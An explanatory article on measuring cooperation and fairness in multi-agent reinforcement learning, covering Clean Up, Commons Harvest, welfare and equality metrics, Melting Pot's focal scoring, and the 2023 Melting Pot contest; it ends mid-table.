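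Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by refraining, no matter how many of the others refrained. The only equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by switching alone, was therefore all twelve using the beam. The group's average return was highest when seven agents refrained and five used it.

The group's best outcome is also unequal, since the five shooters earn more than the other seven agents. An evaluator who selected populations by efficiency alone would choose one in which a minority forces the majority out of play. Selecting by peace would instead favor twelve agents that never fire, even though the group would eat less.

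Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the same diagrams to define social dilemmas for any number of players. Write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average return of cooperators when $\ell$ agents cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ for that of defectors. A game with $N$ agents is a dilemma if

$$R_c(N) > R_d(0), \qquad R_c(N) > R_c(0),$$

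and if defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. As in the conditions for two players listed earlier, mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection and better than being exploited, and either fear or greed is enough as a motive to defect.

Du and colleagues note that such a diagram also shows the smallest number of cooperators at which each cooperator earns more than it would if everyone defected. When this number is larger, agents generally need more coordination to escape the dilemma.

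The diagram separates the returns of cooperators and defectors, which a group average combines. It still averages within each type and depends on which two policies the researcher chooses to compare. Hughes and colleagues had to create their two policies by changing the environment, for example by removing some agents' ability to clean.

### Clean Up and its fixed cleaners

In the commons game, agents help the group by harvesting less. Hughes and colleagues also introduced Clean Up, in which agents must clean a river without reward to make apples grow. The river starts so dirty that no apples can grow, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans it. Once others are cleaning, an agent earns more by collecting apples than by helping to clean.

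Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether a dislike of unequal rewards would help agents cooperate. They trained each agent on

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind the others and the $\beta$ term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt.

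Ordinary selfish learners failed to sustain cooperation. Groups of five "guilty" agents sustained it and earned a large collective return, with two agents consistently doing much of the cleaning. The collective return doesn't show whether those two received a fair share of the apples, so Hughes and colleagues also reported equality and how many waste cells the agents cleaned.

In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues' version of the commons game, one envious agent among the five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined agents that ate too many. But each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, reducing the collective return by the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues plotted apples eaten separately from collective return to show the large loss of reward from fines. Peace, as Perolat and colleagues define it, would have stayed at its maximum throughout,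 because a fine doesn't remove anyone from play.

Training agents on the group's total return doesn't prevent fixed roles. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent version of Clean Up in which two agents start near the apples and two near the waste. When the researchers trained the group on collective return, one agent learned to monopolise the apples and another mainly cleaned. An apple adds the same amount to the total whoever eats it, so this objective gives the agents no reason to leave apples for the cleaner.

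### Three measures, three winners

Scoring a group by its lowest individual return, or by Nash welfare, the geometric mean of its agents' returns, addresses this problem. Among Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent groups, both measures rank the group that shared the work, whose lowest return was 251, above the most productive group.

With seven agents, the measures give conflicting results. The table compares three types of group in Clean Up, averaged over eight runs. "Benevolent" agents receive extra reward when the others do well. Some agents could see the others' true rewards, and some had to estimate them from their observations. The equality figures are calculated from the average returns Mohamed and colleagues list for each rank, from the richest agent to the poorest.

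| Type of agent | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, sees others' rewards | 2,609 | 80 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Benevolent, estimates others' rewards | 1,953 | 199 | 34 | 0.71 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates others' rewards | 1,069 | 151 | 116 | 0.93 |

Collective return is highest for the benevolent agents that see others' rewards, even though two of the seven earn nothing. Nash welfare is highest for the benevolent agents that estimate others' rewards. The two poorest agents in that group earn 34 and 64, and together they do 86% of the cleaning and get 5% of the apples. The poorest member of the inequity-averse group earns more than the poorest member of any other group, and its two poorest members do 34% of the cleaning and get 24% of the apples.

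Which of the last two groups is better depends on one's values. Moving from the benevolent group to the inequity-averse one would give the two cleaners, who have the lowest returns, about 80 more apples each, but the other five positions would each lose at least 135. Scoring by the lowest return leaves out those five losses, while Nash welfare includes them, and here they outweigh the cleaners' gains.

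Equality is less useful here than it looks, because the two benevolent groups have nearly the same score (0.68 and 0.71) even though two agents earn nothing in one group and something in the other.

A high Nash welfare also doesn't prove that agents care about one another. In Commons Harvest, a control group had the highest Nash welfare, 42, and its poorest agent had a return of 31, higher than the poorest agent in any other group. The control agents ignored the others' outcomes, and the only change to their training was a rescaling of their own reward. Mohamed and colleagues therefore don't treat high welfare in that game as evidence of cooperation. The outcome was still good for the poorest agent, so the problem is inferring motives from an outcome score.

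### Taking turns

An unequal episode may be part of a fair arrangement if agents swap roles later. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Escape Room, where agents lose a point by pulling a lever so that others can leave. With five agents, the best possible total is 17 points an episode, when three agents lose 1 point each and two gain 10 each.

Every group that reached this total settled into fixed roles, so the same three agents lost a point in every episode. The researchers then gave the agents a record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced the rewards of any agent that had been ahead. In one five-agent group trained this way, every agent got out in at least a quarter of the episodes, and the lowest average return rose from −1 to 1.27.

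But the total fell to about 13. The ledger gave agents a reason to share the work but no way to agree on whose turn it was. Exactly three agents pulled the lever on the first step in only 18% of episodes, about the rate expected if they had chosen independently at random. The fixed-role group has a higher collective return, at 17 against 13, but a worse lowest individual return. Mohamed and colleagues also had to record how often each agent escaped to tell whether agents were taking turns. Du and colleagues mention an earlier study of Clean Up, with both people and trained agents, that measured turn-taking directly.

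### Who does the work

An evaluator can also measure how evenly agents divide the work itself. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses the Gini formula with labour in place of returns, where an agent's labour is the number of steps on which it uses the cleaning action. With two agents, the measure comes to

$$M = 1 - \frac{|L_1 - L_2|}{L_1 + L_2},$$

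which is 0 if one agent does all the cleaning and 1 if they do equal amounts.

The researchers trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time. When both agents trained on the pair's average reward, all ten runs ended with one cleaner and one free rider, and $M$ was 0. When each agent's reward took account of the other's returns and favored equal ones, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and $M$ averaged 0.74, about what a 63–37 split of the work would give.

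Both kinds of pair cleaned almost equally often (0.28 and 0.30 cleaning actions a step), but pairs that shared the cleaning earned 0.31 points a step, while pairs that did not share it earned 0.18. Measuring only total cleaning would have missed nearly all of this difference.

Equal returns didn't always mean equal work. Pairs trained with the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues had an equality of 0.60 for returns but only 0.22 for labour. The free rider mostly responded by leaving some apples to the cleaner, and did little more cleaning itself. If cleaning is a burden that the game's rewards leave out, only the labour figure shows that one agent still bears most of it.

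The labour measure counts attempts to clean, so an agent that fires its cleaning beam at clear water gets as much credit as one that removes waste. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the cells that agents cleaned.

Sharing the work raised output for these pairs but reduced the apple harvest of Mohamed and colleagues' five-agent group by about 12%. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) found almost no such loss in a ten-agent version of Clean Up. A language model wrote one program to control all ten agents, and a coding agent repeatedly revised the model's instructions, feedback and tools. Gallego told the coding agent to maximise either the group's total reward or the lowest return of any agent.

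| Goal, with programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward per step | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Highest lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the goal was to maximize the total return, the programs assigned some agents to clean permanently. Agents lose 1 point per cleaning shot in this version, so those agents finished far below zero. When the goal was to maximize the lowest return, the coding agent added a way to share the work in all four runs. In three of them, agents took turns cleaning, and in the fourth, they all switched between cleaning and eating at the same time. The coding agent added nothing similar in the four runs where the goal was the highest total.

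With Gemini writing the programs, fairness lowered the reward by about 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop was 18%, apparently because Claude had more trouble writing programs that coordinated rotating roles. Scoring only the total would have shown almost no difference between the two Gemini groups, although the worst-off agent scored about 500 points higher in one of them.

### When returns are negative

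Fines and cleaning costs can make returns negative. The equality formula can then drop below its supposed minimum, and it can also give a high score when every agent does badly. Gallego reports a case in which a different optimisation method produced a program that made every agent clean and none eat. The group lost 2.87 points a step, so each agent lost nearly 300 points over the episode. Equality was a perfect 1.00 because all the agents were equally badly off. A measure of labour equality would also be close to its maximum.

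When the group's total return is negative, the equality formula scores unequal returns higher than equal ones. If one agent has a return of −10 and the other has 0, the gaps sum to 20 when each pair is counted twice. The denominator is 2 × 2 × (−10) = −40, so equality is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If both agents had −5, equality would be 1.

Nash welfare needs an adjustment as well, since a geometric mean makes little sense for negative numbers. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues replace any negative return with zero before taking the mean, so an agent that loses 771 points counts the same as one that earns nothing. One type of group in Commons Harvest averaged a collective return of −1,604 over eight runs and still had a Nash welfare of 15, half that of ordinary selfish learners. This is possible because a run with heavy losses lowers the average no more than a run that scores zero.

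In Escape Room, where the losses are small, they first add 5 points to every return. By that measure, the fixed-role groups score 6.96 and the group that took turns scores 7.50, but a group in which nobody ever escapes scores 5. The gaps depend partly on how many points are added, because a 1-point loss matters less when more are added. Scoring by the lowest return needs no adjustment and would have revealed all of these failures, although it doesn't show how many agents are doing badly.

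### Groups without outsiders

Most of these studies test a group in self-play, with agents that trained together or run the same program. Every agent is under test, so $m = N$ in the notation used earlier, the focal mean equals the whole-population mean, and the background mean is undefined. The evaluator can choose between totals, minimums and measures of equality, but all of these describe how the group's members treat each other.

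A group can do well on all of these measures and still be easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" because they cooperate only when the whole population is guilty. They also argue that agents trained on a group reward adapt too closely to the co-players they trained with.

Gallego's rotating programs show why self-play can conceal this. Each agent uses its own number and the current step to determine whether it is on cleaning duty. An outsider that skipped its shifts would gain apples and avoid the reward lost by cleaning, and the schedule alone would not stop it. Gallego makes the related point that, because one program controls every agent, the result solves a scheduling problem and doesn't show that self-interested agents would keep to the schedule.

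Some of the experiments mix different kinds of agent. Perolat and colleagues put one armed agent among eleven unarmed ones, and Hughes and colleagues put one envious agent among four selfish ones. In both cases the agents learned alongside one another, so none of them met a stranger. Du and colleagues treat cooperation with strangers as a separate problem, in which an agent has to reciprocate with partners willing to cooperate, resist those that aren't, and adapt to conventions it hasn't seen before.

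*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested current language models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest whose hidden rules change from one episode to the next. In teams of five copies of the same model, learning the rules often improved performance, but the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in the harvest game. In a group of five different models, a single cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for the others to eat, which lowered its own return, but it couldn't keep the apples in the harvest game from running out.

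## Melting Pot's choice to score only the agents under test

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test agents with co-players they had never met, because self-play can't show how agents behave with unfamiliar ones. The first version, from 2021, had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Most scenarios include background agents, called bots, that come with the suite.

### From training to score

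A test takes four steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on a substrate. They can use any method and as much practice as they like, but they can't train against the bots.
2. The evaluator chooses a scenario for that substrate and puts bots in the background places.
3. The evaluator fills each focal place with an agent drawn at random from the trained group. Policies stay fixed during the test, although a policy can respond to what the agent sees others do.
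4. The evaluator averages the focal agents' returns over many episodes, which gives the focal per-capita return.

Each draw in the third step is independent, so a group can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents have learned to play Clean Up with two permanent cleaners and five that only eat. In one scenario, four focal agents join three bots that never clean. The chance of drawing four eaters is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and in those episodes nobody cleans the river. Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalised specialists because they wanted agents that could take on any role a situation required.

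Melting Pot's designers also trained the bots by reinforcement learning, but often used a special reward instead of the game's own. For example, a bot that always plays rock in a rock-paper-scissors game learned to do so from a reward for playing rock. For more complicated behaviour, the designers trained several skills and combined them with simple rules. One bot in the game Clean Up, for instance, cleans only if other players are cleaning.

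### Filling every place with one policy

Some scenarios have no bots. In universalization mode, the evaluator draws one agent from the trained group and fills every player slot with a copy of it, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. As in self-play, all the players are focal, so exploitation can't raise the score unless it also raises the group's total.

Specialists tend to score poorly on this test. In the Clean Up example, seven copies of a cleaner would leave the apples uneaten, and seven copies of an eater would have no apples to eat. Something similar happened in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, a game in which agents carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions going. Agents trained with one algorithm, OPRE, earned 238 points each in self-play and between 139 and 178 beside bots, but only 1.5 in universalization mode. This would be a serious problem for a developer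 releasing many copies of one policy, but much less of one for a developer who always deploys the whole group together.

Leibo and colleagues note that researchers could easily build this test into training, in which case it would no longer measure how agents cope with something new. They included it mainly to diagnose failures.

### Reasons for leaving out the bots' returns

Leibo and colleagues wanted a score that is easy to interpret and tests how algorithms cope with unfamiliar agents. Agapiou and colleagues later added the practical reason that the total return can't serve as a measure for the whole suite, because it is always zero in the purely competitive games.

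That rules out the total return as the only measure. Evaluators could still report it for the other games, and Agapiou and colleagues describe a clear majority of the scenarios as having mixed incentives. The aim of testing generalization doesn't settle whose returns to count either, because the novelty comes from the unseen bots, which would be just as unfamiliar if the evaluator also counted their returns.

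A better argument for focal scoring is that it makes differences between algorithms easier to see. In a scenario with four focal agents and twelve bots, three quarters of the returns in the whole-population mean come from bots. If one algorithm's agents each earn 40 points more than another's and the bots earn the same beside both, the whole-population mean differs by only 10.

The focal score also follows from how Leibo and colleagues define a scenario. Once the bots' policies are fixed, a game for $N$ players becomes a game for the $m$ focal players, with the bots as part of the surroundings. The focal score is the mean return in that smaller game. This makes new tests easy to produce, because researchers can create a new environment by swapping in new bots instead of programming one. But it also means that the bots' losses don't count toward the score.

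In many scenarios, an agent that pursues its own return still has to consider the others. Allelopathic Harvest is a berry-growing game in which fruit ripens faster when most patches hold the same colour. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green. If the focal agents keep planting red, everyone does worse, including them, so focal scoring favours planting green as the bots do.

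Like the visit to seven cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, other scenarios reward exploitation. In a Clean Up scenario with four bots that do little except clean, the recommended policy is to eat and let the bots clean.

Counting everyone's returns wouldn't always discourage an agent from gaining at others' expense. Melting Pot includes a version of Chicken, a game in which each player chooses to be a "dove" or a "hawk". Two doves get 3 points each, two hawks get nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. The recommended policy for a lone focal agent among doves is to play hawk. Compared with playing dove, this raises the pair's total from 6 to 7, so it raises both the focal mean and the whole-population mean while lowering the background mean.

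### What a score of 1 means

Returns have different scales in different games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them for each scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F - F_{\text{worst}}}{F_{\text{best}} - F_{\text{worst}}} .$$

$F_{\text{worst}}$ and $F_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest focal returns of any agent Melting Pot tested. The worst agent is often one that moves at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario, with its bots, to maximise its own return.

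Where an exploiter sets the upper end of the scale, a score near 1 means that an agent earned about as much as a selfish agent trained against the same bots. That is impressive for an agent that has never met those bots, but it isn't necessarily a sign of good behaviour. Among the seven cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter earned 55.7 and the random agent 1.9. Agents trained with the V-MPO algorithm earned 21.3, for a score of 0.36, so an agent would have to take considerably more from the cooperators to approach a score of 1.

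Exploiters don't always score highest. In some competitive games, the bots were so strong that the exploiters never learned to beat them, while agents trained by self-play had faced opponents that improved along with them. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the exploiters fell short because they were selfish. When a scenario has several focal places, several exploiters train in it together, each for its own return, so they face the same social dilemma as any other group of selfish agents.

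In the Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, the four exploiters didn't clean either and earned nothing. The best agents in that scenario, trained with a version of V-MPO on the group's reward, earned 28.4 each and so received a score of 1. The same agents earned 188.6 each in self-play. In the open version of Commons Harvest, fourteen exploiters playing with two bots earned 16.1 each, about the same as selfish agents that had never met the bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group might set a better upper limit.

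A score of 0 can mislead too. In self-play in the same harvest game, agents that moved at random earned 30 each, while trained selfish agents earned only about 16 because they stripped the patches bare. The results in universalization mode were almost identical to those in self-play, so a score of 0 there represents a trained agent, and the random agent scores higher.

Agapiou and colleagues found more cases of this kind in Melting Pot 2.0, which has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. They list scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than a random agent, and warn that this makes other agents' scores look artificially high. They also describe a problem in Coins, where a player loses points when its partner takes a coin of the player's colour. The random agent had a large negative return there, so every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.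 In an invented example, if the random agent earns −90 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that earns 0 by constant defection gets a normalized score of 0.9.

Later researchers often keep the Melting Pot 2.0 range fixed, so new agents can score above 1. Tešić and colleagues describe this use of the range in the 2023 contest. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduces a training method that rewards agents for actions that benefit both them and their co-players. It reports that the method averaged 1.63 on two Commons Harvest scenarios, compared with 0.83 for the exploiter. A score of 1 is therefore a reference point set by the earlier agents, and cooperative agents can exceed it where selfish training had failed to.

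### Selfish and prosocial agents in 2021

Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. They trained a selfish version of each on individual reward and a prosocial version on the group's mean reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

The prosocial versions generally had lower focal scores. Leibo and colleagues explain that during self-play these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them in the tests. The table shows returns per focal agent for the two versions of V-MPO, which had the best average of the three algorithms.

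| Game | Test | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Self-play | 7.3 | 18.6 | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Universalization | 7.2 | 18.3 | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One visitor, seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | One visitor, seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 33.3 | 10.1 | 60.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Six residents, two cooperators | 10.8 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
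| Prisoner's dilemma | Six residents, two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Clean Up | Self-play | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Clean Up | Three visitors, four bots that clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| Clean Up | Four residents, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Self-play | 16.3 | 65.7 | – |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Fourteen residents, two greedy bots | 16.2 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
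| Commons Harvest: Open | Ten residents, six greedy bots | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prosocial agents earned two and a half times as much as the selfish ones when each kind played among themselves, but less than a third as much when they were lone visitors.

Exploitation by defectors can't explain the result among seven cooperators, and the higher payoff for defecting explains only part of it. In the 2021 version of the game, a player gets 3 points for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 for defecting on one, so a defector should earn about a third more per encounter. The selfish visitor earned three and a half times as much, so most of the gap must have another source, such as how many encounters each visitor had. A high focal return in this scenario therefore reflects general competence with unfamiliar players as well as willingness to exploit them.

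Bots that retaliate should in theory protect themselves. With the seven bots that tolerate only one defection, the recommended policy is to cooperate until near the end of the episode, but the selfish visitor still did much better than the prosocial one. Even when a scenario's best policy is cooperative, the more cooperative of two real agents may not score higher.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of scenarios. The 2021 prisoner's dilemma has seven tests besides self-play. If they all count equally, the raw returns give the selfish version of V-MPO a mean score of 0.59 and the prosocial version 0.46. In the three tests with a lone visitor, the means are 0.49 and 0.10. Across the universalization test and the two tests with six residents, the prosocial version leads by 0.87 to 0.65. All of these figures count only focal returns. An evaluator who expects to deploy one agent among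 strangers would choose a different agent from one who expects to deploy most of the population.

Clean Up was the main exception to the prosocial agents' low scores. Only the prosocial versions learned policies that were significantly better than random there. The selfish agents earned nothing in self-play because nobody cleaned. Three selfish V-MPO agents earned 280.5 each when they joined four bots that cleaned for them. This focal score counts apples that grew because the bots cleaned, and it doesn't show that the selfish agents couldn't have kept the river clean themselves.

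In Commons Harvest, prosocial agents scored higher than selfish ones when playing with two greedy bots, but slightly lower with six, presumably because the bots took much of what the prosocial agents left. In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents scored lower on average, but these agents did best in several games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The scenarios and the training set-up had both changed since 2021, so it's unclear which was responsible for the difference.

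### How the bots fared

Leibo and colleagues tried two secondary measures: the background bots' average return and how equally returns are spread among those bots. The second would show whether any benefit or harm from the newcomers falls evenly.

On average, bots earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones. Scoring by background return would therefore often have reversed the focal ranking. The exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where players must work together to earn much. Although their training reward included everyone's return, the prosocial agents never learned these games properly and were poor partners. Leibo and colleagues suspect a known problem with shared rewards, in which an agent gets credit for its partners' work and so learns to do little.

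Prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' returns less equal. But in Chicken, they greatly raised the bots' average return while making the returns slightly less equal. A bot that plays hawk gets 5 points from a dove, and Leibo and colleagues think there were too few prosocial agents for every bot to find one to exploit.

This example also shows why background return would be a poor primary score. The bots gained partly by exploiting the tested agents, so selecting for background return alone would favour agents that any hawk could exploit. The whole-population mean similarly favoured a cooperative visitor among seven defectors in the eight-player example.

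Leibo and colleagues count negative returns as zero, so their equality measure hides losses, as Nash welfare did in the commons studies. They also give the measure's lowest value as 0, although with four bots it can't fall below 0.25.

A more serious limitation is that they left out resident-mode scenarios because these have too few bots for a large sample. A lone outsider can do worst in that setting, as with the guest that lost all its points to seven residents in the eight-player example. Equality has no useful meaning for a single bot, but an evaluator could still average its return over many episodes.

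### Harm compared with what?

Whether the focal population harms the bots depends on what the bots would have earned without it, as with the learner that faced an extortioner. Leibo and colleagues describe checking whether introducing the focal population lowers the background return. But a game usually needs a player in every slot, and the focal population's slots could be filled in several ways.

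Take the visitor that defects on seven cooperators in the eight-player example, leaving each host with 18 points. The size of the harm depends on the comparison:

| What happens to the visitor's place | Each host's return | Harm from the defector |
|---|---|---|
| It stays empty | 18 | 0 |
| A player that cooperates half the time takes it | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| An eighth cooperator takes it | 21 | 3 |

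Measured against an empty place, the defector does no harm, because each host would just play one game fewer if the place were empty. In a commons game, the same comparison could make even a restrained visitor appear harmful, because any extra eater leaves fewer apples for the others, at least in the short run.

If the bots stand for people, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, it seems most useful to compare the agent with another bot in its place. A new self-driving car usually replaces a car with a human driver, and the people around it would want to know whether the change has made the roads better or worse. But the result then depends on how the bots behave. For example, replacing one of twelve greedy harvesters with a slightly less greedy agent would count as a benefit.

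The 2021 results don't use any of these baselines. Leibo and colleagues scaled background returns from the worst algorithm to the best, as they did for focal returns. This shows which agents left the bots better off than other agents did, but if every algorithm's agents had harmed the bots, the least harmful would still have scored highest.

Counting the bots' returns also assumes that those returns measure something that matters to the bots. The designers trained many of the bots on special rewards, but the background return counts the game's ordinary rewards. The four Clean Up bots that mostly clean rarely eat apples. Their background return is likely to stay low whether the visitors help them or eat everything, so it would be a poor measure of free riding. In one version of Commons Harvest, the designers penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of a room, so that each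 would keep to its own half and make a good partner. Those bots pass up apples on the other side, so their return is lower than the game would allow.

An evaluator can still treat the background return as what a person would have received by behaving the same way in the bot's place. This interpretation doesn't depend on what the bot learned to pursue, but it works better for bots trained on the game's real reward, which some scenarios use, than for bots that ignore most of that reward. Comparing background returns across scenarios mixes the two kinds of bot.

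### What later users of Melting Pot report

Recent work that uses Melting Pot mostly reports the tested agents' returns or a measure of the whole group. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent in 30 Melting Pot scenarios and reported its average reward in each. In some prisoner's dilemma scenarios, the agent defected on partners that had started by defecting, which led them to cooperate. The partners' returns would show whether they also ended up better off.

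*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports only focal returns for Melting Pot, which leaves a similar question open. Its five focal agents played alongside two greedy bots and kept more apple patches alive than agents trained by standard methods. The bots could have benefited from the healthier patches, or the focal agents could have driven the bots away with the beam. The 2021 description of a similar scenario recommends hitting such bots whenever they come too close to a patch. Either would raise the focal return, and the background return would help distinguish them.

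In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), Yang, Jeong and colleagues paired their agent with Melting Pot's own bots and measured only their agent's reward. This loses little, because they define the task so that both partners receive the same reward. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports one normalised return per method for Clean Up and two other games. Because the best method in each game is set to 100% and the worst to 0%, the figures don't show how well any method did in absolute terms or which agents received the reward.

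Other researchers use Melting Pot's games without its bots. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) examines performance and fairness within a group playing Clean Up. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several of the games to run faster and added a measure of behaviour for each, because they considered returns insufficient. They count cleaned river tiles in Clean Up and apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. The tile count could reveal the selfish visitors who live off other agents' cleaning if the evaluator counts each agent's tiles separately.

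The mixed-model contest in OpenSocialJax comes closer to measuring effects on co-players. Guo and colleagues reported what each of the five language models earned in the mixed group and in a team of its own copies. In the Clean Up variant, Claude Opus 5.5, the model that kept the river clean, earned far less than it had with its copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team also gathered more apples than any uniform team except Claude's, so the group total alone would have made the mixed team look successful.

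All five models were under test, so there was no background population, but the comparison gives each agent an explicit baseline. That baseline isn't neutral, because a model whose copies cooperate badly starts from a low return and can appear to benefit from playing with almost any other models, while a model that cooperates well with itself has more return to lose.

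## The 2023 Melting Pot contest

In 2023, researchers from MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation invited outside teams to compete on Melting Pot. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. Earlier tests had used general-purpose learning algorithms, but in the contest many designers were trying to raise the focal score.

The organisers were interested in more than that score. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", in many environments and with many kinds of partner. They write social welfare as the sum of all players' returns,

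$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i ,$$

which is $N$ times the whole-population mean. Yet they ranked entrants by focal per-capita return. If $F_s$ is an entry's focal per-capita return in scenario $s$, and $P$ is the distribution of scenarios, their formula for cooperative intelligence comes to

$$CI = \int F_s \, dP(s) .$$

Welfare affects the result only through the choice of scenarios, not through this formula. The organisers limited the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, makes the stronger claim that agents must cooperate to get a high return.

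A scenario can meet the organisers' condition without supporting the stronger claim. In the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a visitor among seven cooperators can earn 21 points by cooperating, and everyone else earns 21 too, so its goals and the group's welfare are compatible. But it earns 35 if it defects. The contest's public scenarios included a visit to unconditional cooperators and a visit to altruistic bots in Clean Up, where a visitor can eat while the bots clean.

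The organisers expected to learn something about their definition of cooperative intelligence. One goal listed in *Melting Pot Contest*, the abstract for NeurIPS, which hosted the event, was to find out what kinds of entry current definitions produce.

### Rules and scoring

The contest used four games: the prisoner's dilemma arena (8 players), Clean Up (7), Allelopathic Harvest (16) and Territory: Rooms (9). Each team submitted one population per game. Entrants could use 22 public scenarios, including the bots in them, however they liked, whereas Melting Pot's usual protocol forbids training against the test bots. The organisers kept another 51 scenarios hidden.

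| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Each team chose up to three submissions for the final, and its best one counted. Eight weaker submissions ran for only 20 episodes per scenario, according to Tešić and colleagues.

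According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the evaluator rescaled the focal return in each scenario against the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines, averaged the results within each game, and then averaged the four games. Every game therefore had the same weight, so a scenario counted for more in a game that had fewer of them. Clean Up had nine public scenarios and Allelopathic Harvest had three, so in the development phase one Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted as much as three Clean Up scenarios.

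AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let entrants design agents as they wished, provided the agents didn't connect to outside resources during evaluation. Teams could therefore write policies by hand, and no rule stopped focal agents from recognising one another. The agents had no separate communication channel but could signal through their actions.

All focal agents in an episode came from the same team, and the team's score was their mean return. A team therefore had no reason to sacrifice some members' returns to raise a leader's, as Southampton's team had done, but it could still gain by exploiting outsiders.

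### What happened to the bots

Trivedi and colleagues compared focal and background returns for the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worst among entries that used hand-written rules. The winning entry, from team Marlshmallows, was a set of hand-written policies, one for each game.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* charts the same comparison for each of the four games. The organisers take these charts as further evidence that a contest needs measures besides mean focal return.

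Separating the games matters because a low background return doesn't always mean that the focal agents did harm. The public scenarios for Territory: Rooms included two with aggressive bots and two with bots that did nothing. Players earn points there by claiming walls, so a bot that does nothing should earn nothing, whoever it plays with. When the bots are aggressive, a low background return may only mean that the focal agents defended themselves well. The comparison also lacks a baseline for what the bots would otherwise have earned.

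### Removing the outsider in Territory: Rooms

In Territory: Rooms, players start in separate rooms and claim walls by touching them or firing a claiming beam. Each claimed wall gives its owner reward at random intervals. Players also have a zapping beam, which can destroy walls and remove other players for the rest of the episode. A removed player's walls become unclaimed.

Marlshmallows' agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the claiming beam. If a neighbour didn't perform the same routine, they treated it as a background player. An agent could usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team added a second signal for later meetings. When two players first saw each other, both had to fire the claiming beam. A focal agent needed this signal at most eight times, so the others classified any player that fired more often as a background player.

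After identifying their neighbours, the agents claimed any reachable wall that was free or belonged to a background player. At step 70, or earlier if a background player broke in, they became more aggressive and broke through walls to reach other areas. They attacked background players within reach, using the delay before an opponent could fire again, and retreated when injured.

Trivedi and colleagues describe an episode of this kind with two focal agents and one bot. The focal agents removed the bot and then shared its territory. The organisers call the behaviour antisocial, although they don't say whether the bot was an aggressor.

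An invented example shows how different scores would treat such an episode. Suppose three players hold equal shares of the walls and would each earn 30 points. Two of them remove the third at the start and split its walls, so those two earn 45 each.

| Measure | All three share | Two remove the third |
|---|---|---|
| Focal mean | 30 | 45 |
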